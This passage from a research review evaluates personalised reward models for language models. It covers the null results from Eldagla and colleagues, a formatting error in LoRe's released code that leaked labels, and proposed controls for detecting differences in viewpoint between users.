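Dong and colleagues tested eight methods on the three datasets in which they had measured disagreement: the synthetic PersonalLLM and P-SOUPS, and Reddit TL;DR. The gap in accuracy between methods reached 36% where users strongly disagreed. Some of the personalised methods failed, so a developer should not expect a gain that large from personalisation. On P-SOUPS, two of them did not improve even with more training data, including one that simply puts a user's identifier at the start of the prompt.

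Li and colleagues' method was the most accurate on all three datasets. It trains a single reward model on everyone's choices but gives it a learned vector for each user. It did up to 6% better than the second-best method, which trains a separate reward model for each person. For the PersonalLLM user who usually disagrees with the majority, however, Li and colleagues' method was only partly successful, while separate training worked and a shared reward model failed. Training on other people's choices can evidently skew the predictions for an unusual user towards what those people prefer.

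The best method for new users was trained in advance to infer preferences from examples. With 30 to 300 pairs per new user, it nearly matched the accuracy of separate reward models trained on the full data. The median PRISM participant supplied fewer than 30 pairs.

On TL;DR, where people made the choices, nearly all the methods were about equally accurate, which is consistent with that dataset leaving little room for personalisation. Chen and colleagues report a much larger advantage for their method, PAL. They describe it as 36% more accurate than the previous best method for TL;DR labellers it had not been trained on. But in Bose and colleagues' comparison, PAL correctly predicted 63.8% of the choices of labellers it had not been trained on, and an ordinary reward model predicted 64.3%. The size of PAL's advantage depends on the method it is compared with and on the experimental set-up.

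Dong and colleagues also tested for side effects by taking a reward model already trained in safety and reasoning and training it further on individual users' choices. Its scores on safety and reasoning tests fell by up to 20% with the synthetic users but hardly changed with TL;DR. Some of that loss may come from further training on a narrow dataset rather than from personalisation, so a fair comparison would include a shared reward model trained further on the same data. If personalisation does cause the loss, a developer would be giving up some safety for gains that have so far been large only with simulated people.

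### Separating the shared part from the personal part

An accurate personalised model may owe its accuracy mostly to preferences that everyone shares. Eldagla and colleagues designed a method that separates the two. Like LoRe, it gives people different weights on a few shared directions, but it splits the weights into a population term and a personal term:

$$r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)^{\top} V(\bar{w} + \delta_u)$$

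Here e(x, y) is an embedding of 4,096 numbers from an existing reward model, which stays fixed. The columns of V are the shared directions, w̄ contains the population's weights, and δ_u is the difference between person u's weights and the population's. Weights can be negative, so one person can dislike what another likes even if V has only one column. Setting every δ_u to zero gives everyone the same reward model, and the change in accuracy shows how much the personal terms contribute.

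Adding personal terms did not measurably improve accuracy on Community Alignment. Across 200 annotators with a median of 225 pairs each, accuracy changed by −0.0007 (± 0.0019), or less than a tenth of a percentage point. The result was the same without the penalty that keeps personal terms small, and also for the 37 annotators with at least 250 pairs. For 60 newcomers, adding a personal term never predicted choices better than the population's weights alone. With only five pairs per newcomer, accuracy was about one percentage point lower, a difference within the noise. On PRISM, a direction fitted to one participant predicted that participant's choices no better than a direction fitted to someone else.

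The shared part raised accuracy on Community Alignment from the original reward model's 64% to 67%, and it helped newcomers about as much as the people it was fitted to. Anyone who compared a personalised model only with the original reward model would have mistaken this gain for an effect of personalisation.

Eldagla and colleagues checked whether their method could find personal preferences at all by testing it on data with preferences they had added themselves. They created 60 synthetic users who judged the same responses but had different tastes, such as in style. They also took the embeddings of real PRISM responses and added a preference that divided users into two opposed groups.

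| Data | One direction for everyone | Each person's own direction |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic users | 52% | 91% |
| PRISM with a planted preference | 57% | 88% |
| PRISM with nothing planted | 57% | 54% |
| Community Alignment | 67% | 67% |

The first three rows compare a direction fitted to the whole population with one fitted to each user, and the last row compares the model without its personal terms to the same model with them.

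These controls show that the method can work, but the planted preference on PRISM was very strong. It was half as large as the typical distance between the embeddings of two real responses, and it was present in every pair. If the differences between responses were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, any one direction would account for about 1/64 of the distance, so the planted contrast would be about 32 times stronger than an ordinary one. Real embeddings are less even than that, but a contrast between religious and secular replies that appears in only a few pairs would still be far harder to detect than the planted one. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that their controls do not rule out weaker preferences or ones that the embedding represents differently.

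### A formatting error in LoRe

The null result conflicts with the published results for LoRe. Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe was 71% accurate on PRISM, compared with 62.5% for an ordinary reward model. They had fewer than four training examples per person, yet LoRe was as accurate for new people as for those whose choices it had learned its basis functions from.

Eldagla and colleagues used the released code and got an accuracy of about 98%, which is implausibly high for human choices. They found that the code stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected response as a list, so the rejected one reached the model inside brackets and quotation marks. A reward model could therefore identify the chosen response from the punctuation. Testing on new pairs did not expose the flaw because those pairs had it too. When both responses were formatted alike, accuracy fell to about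 59%, the same as the original reward model's accuracy without any fitting.

Eldagla and colleagues write that the LoRe team confirmed in private correspondence that the error had affected the published accuracies. It is unclear why those accuracies were near 71% rather than 98%, or why the ordinary reward model in the same comparison gained so much less from the error. Until someone repeats the experiment with clean data, LoRe's published advantage on PRISM is not good evidence that it personalises.

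The corrected version of LoRe also fitted its training data too closely. On Community Alignment, it predicted 99.5% of the choices it had trained on but only 61% of new ones, three percentage points fewer than the original reward model did. Eldagla and colleagues' method predicted 72.5% of its training choices and 67% of new ones, and they attribute the difference to their method's stronger penalties on large weights.

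### Two positive results with real people

Movva and colleagues improved AUC on Community Alignment by up to 1.1% by giving each person their own weight for paragraphs versus lists. They suggest that personalising everything might bring larger gains, but at the risk of echo chambers. Eldagla and colleagues' method can personalise in any direction that the embedding represents, but it brought no gain on the same dataset.

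The difference in measures probably does not explain the conflict between the two results. If the scores follow bell curves, an increase in AUC from 0.70 to 0.711 corresponds to about 0.8 percentage points of accuracy. Eldagla and colleagues' test should have detected a gain of that size, since their results varied by only about 0.2 points between runs.

Movva and colleagues had an easier estimation problem because they already knew which feature divided people most. They had to learn only one number per person, which they kept close to the population's value unless the person's choices clearly supported a different one. A method that must discover the relevant directions as well as each person's weights can easily miss such a weak signal. But some of the 1.1% improvement may not come from personalisation, because they estimated the common weight from the less active annotators and tested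 on the more active ones. If the active annotators as a group like lists more or less than the others do, adjusting their weights would improve predictions even if they all had identical tastes. Comparing the personal weights with a single weight refitted to the active annotators would show whether personalisation itself helps.

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, also found that meaningful features help when there are few choices to learn from. About 450 people each made 20 choices between actions in moral dilemmas, and another 449 chose between films. A language model proposed ten dimensions on which the options might differ, such as "tradition adherence" for the dilemmas. The researchers located each dimension in a fixed embedding and fitted a separate preference model to each person. Models restricted to these dimensions predicted held-out choices better than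 models restricted to ten random dimensions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films.

The experiment suggests that 20 choices can be informative if the options differ in ways that matter to people and the model uses only a few dimensions. The gains do not show that people differ. If most participants find the same action more ethical, a model fitted to one person's choices will learn the common view and predict that person well. A single model fitted to everyone might have done equally well or better.

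Wojtowicz and colleagues also asked some participants to confirm or remove each of the model's guesses about their preferences. This raised accuracy on dilemmas by a further 4.5 points. It made no reliable difference on films (−0.7 points), yet participants still preferred the profile based on their corrections. People's approval of a personalised model is therefore weak evidence that it predicts their choices.

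The researchers applied the same procedure to chatbot responses but did not test the resulting dimensions with participants. The language model generated dimensions that included conciseness, structure, actionability, clarity, emotional resonance and depth, and none of these six is a viewpoint. The dimensions captured 6% of the variation between responses, compared with about 15% for dilemmas and films.

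### Explaining the null result

PRISM has so few choices per person that a lack of data is a natural explanation, but 15 pairs per user were enough to recover the planted preference, and personal terms did not help even for the most prolific Community Alignment annotators. However, each Community Alignment choice is among four responses and can yield three pairs, so 250 pairs may represent only about 83 decisions, few of which may involve a viewpoint on which people differ. Developers can collect more relevant choices, without asking for more choices in total, by selecting which pairs to show. In one of Poddar and colleagues' simulated control tasks, asking about the most informative pairs halved the number of questions needed. Movva and colleagues also learned formatting tastes from fewer conversations when they picked pairs that contrasted paragraphs strongly with lists.

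The null result on PRISM may also be partly due to participants judging different prompts, which makes them hard to compare. Participants wrote their own prompts, and a prompt can reveal what its author wants. Someone who asks how to pray for a dead parent probably wants a religious reply, and a shared reward model can learn to prefer one for prompts like that. The personal term would then add little, even though people's preferences differ. Still, this doesn't make personal preferences impossible to recover, since the planted one was recoverable with the same prompts. Community Alignment has many prompts judged by at least ten people, so an analysis restricted to those prompts could check how much this matters.

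The similarity in viewpoint between responses explains the null result on PRISM better than the one on Community Alignment. In the 70–30 population, knowing each person's view adds about 23 percentage points of accuracy on pairs that differ only in viewpoint. Such pairs would have to make up nearly 2% of a dataset to raise overall accuracy by 0.4 points, about the smallest gain that Eldagla and colleagues could have distinguished from noise. PRISM may well contain fewer. In Community Alignment, one response recommends traditional, cautious choices more than the other in 20% of pairs, so annotators had many chances to express a preference about that, even if many chose on other grounds.

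The fixed embedding may also hide differences in viewpoint. It comes from a reward model trained to give each response one score for everybody, and such training doesn't require the model to distinguish two replies that are equally good but express different values. There is a hint of this in Eldagla and colleagues' own data. They derived directions in the embedding for several concepts by comparing contrasting texts, and the directions for "safety" and "values" were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. This similarity depends partly on how a language model wrote the texts. Neither of their controls tests whether differences in viewpoint are lost when text is converted to embeddings, because they planted the PRISM preference in the embeddings and derived the synthetic users' choices from embeddings too.

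Finally, people may differ little in what they want from the responses they saw. The population's weights worked as well for newcomers as for anyone else, as we would expect if tastes were mostly shared. However, Movva and colleagues' estimates suggest that moderate differences would barely show up in overall accuracy. By a rough calculation, a model given every annotator's exact slope would gain about 1.4 percentage points from paragraphs versus lists but only about 0.4 from the next most divisive feature. If Eldagla and colleagues' method could learn the slopes, they should have detected at least part of the larger gain. They did not, which suggests a limitation in the method or the embedding, at least for formatting, so their result is only weak evidence that people's values are alike.

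### A test that plants the preference earlier

The most useful next control would introduce artificial preferences through the labels of real responses instead of through their embeddings. A language model would judge which of two responses is more traditional and which is more secular. Half of the simulated users would choose the more traditional response, and half the more secular one. On pairs with no such difference, they would keep a real annotator's choice. Researchers could then test whether Eldagla and colleagues' method recovers the two groups from PRISM and from Community Alignment, with the same number of pairs per person as in the real data.

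If it recovers them from Community Alignment but not from PRISM, the likely cause is that PRISM's responses are too alike. If it fails on both, the researchers could repeat the test after training the embedding model further on the same labels. Success would then suggest that the fixed embedding was the problem. Increasing the number of pairs per user would show whether there was too little data, and giving the same prompts to many simulated users would show whether it matters that users share prompts.

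If the method recovers both groups from realistic amounts of data, the remaining possible explanation lies in people's preferences, and only new human choices can test it. Participants would all judge the same pairs of replies, which would differ in viewpoint but match in length, format and usefulness, and then judge them again some weeks later. Researchers could then check, without a reward model, whether a person's choices on half of the pairs predict their choices on the other half better than another participant's choices do. If they don't, but people repeat their earlier answers, their preferences are either widely shared or too specific to each question to carry over to another. If people don't repeat their answers either, there was little stable preference for a personalised model to learn.
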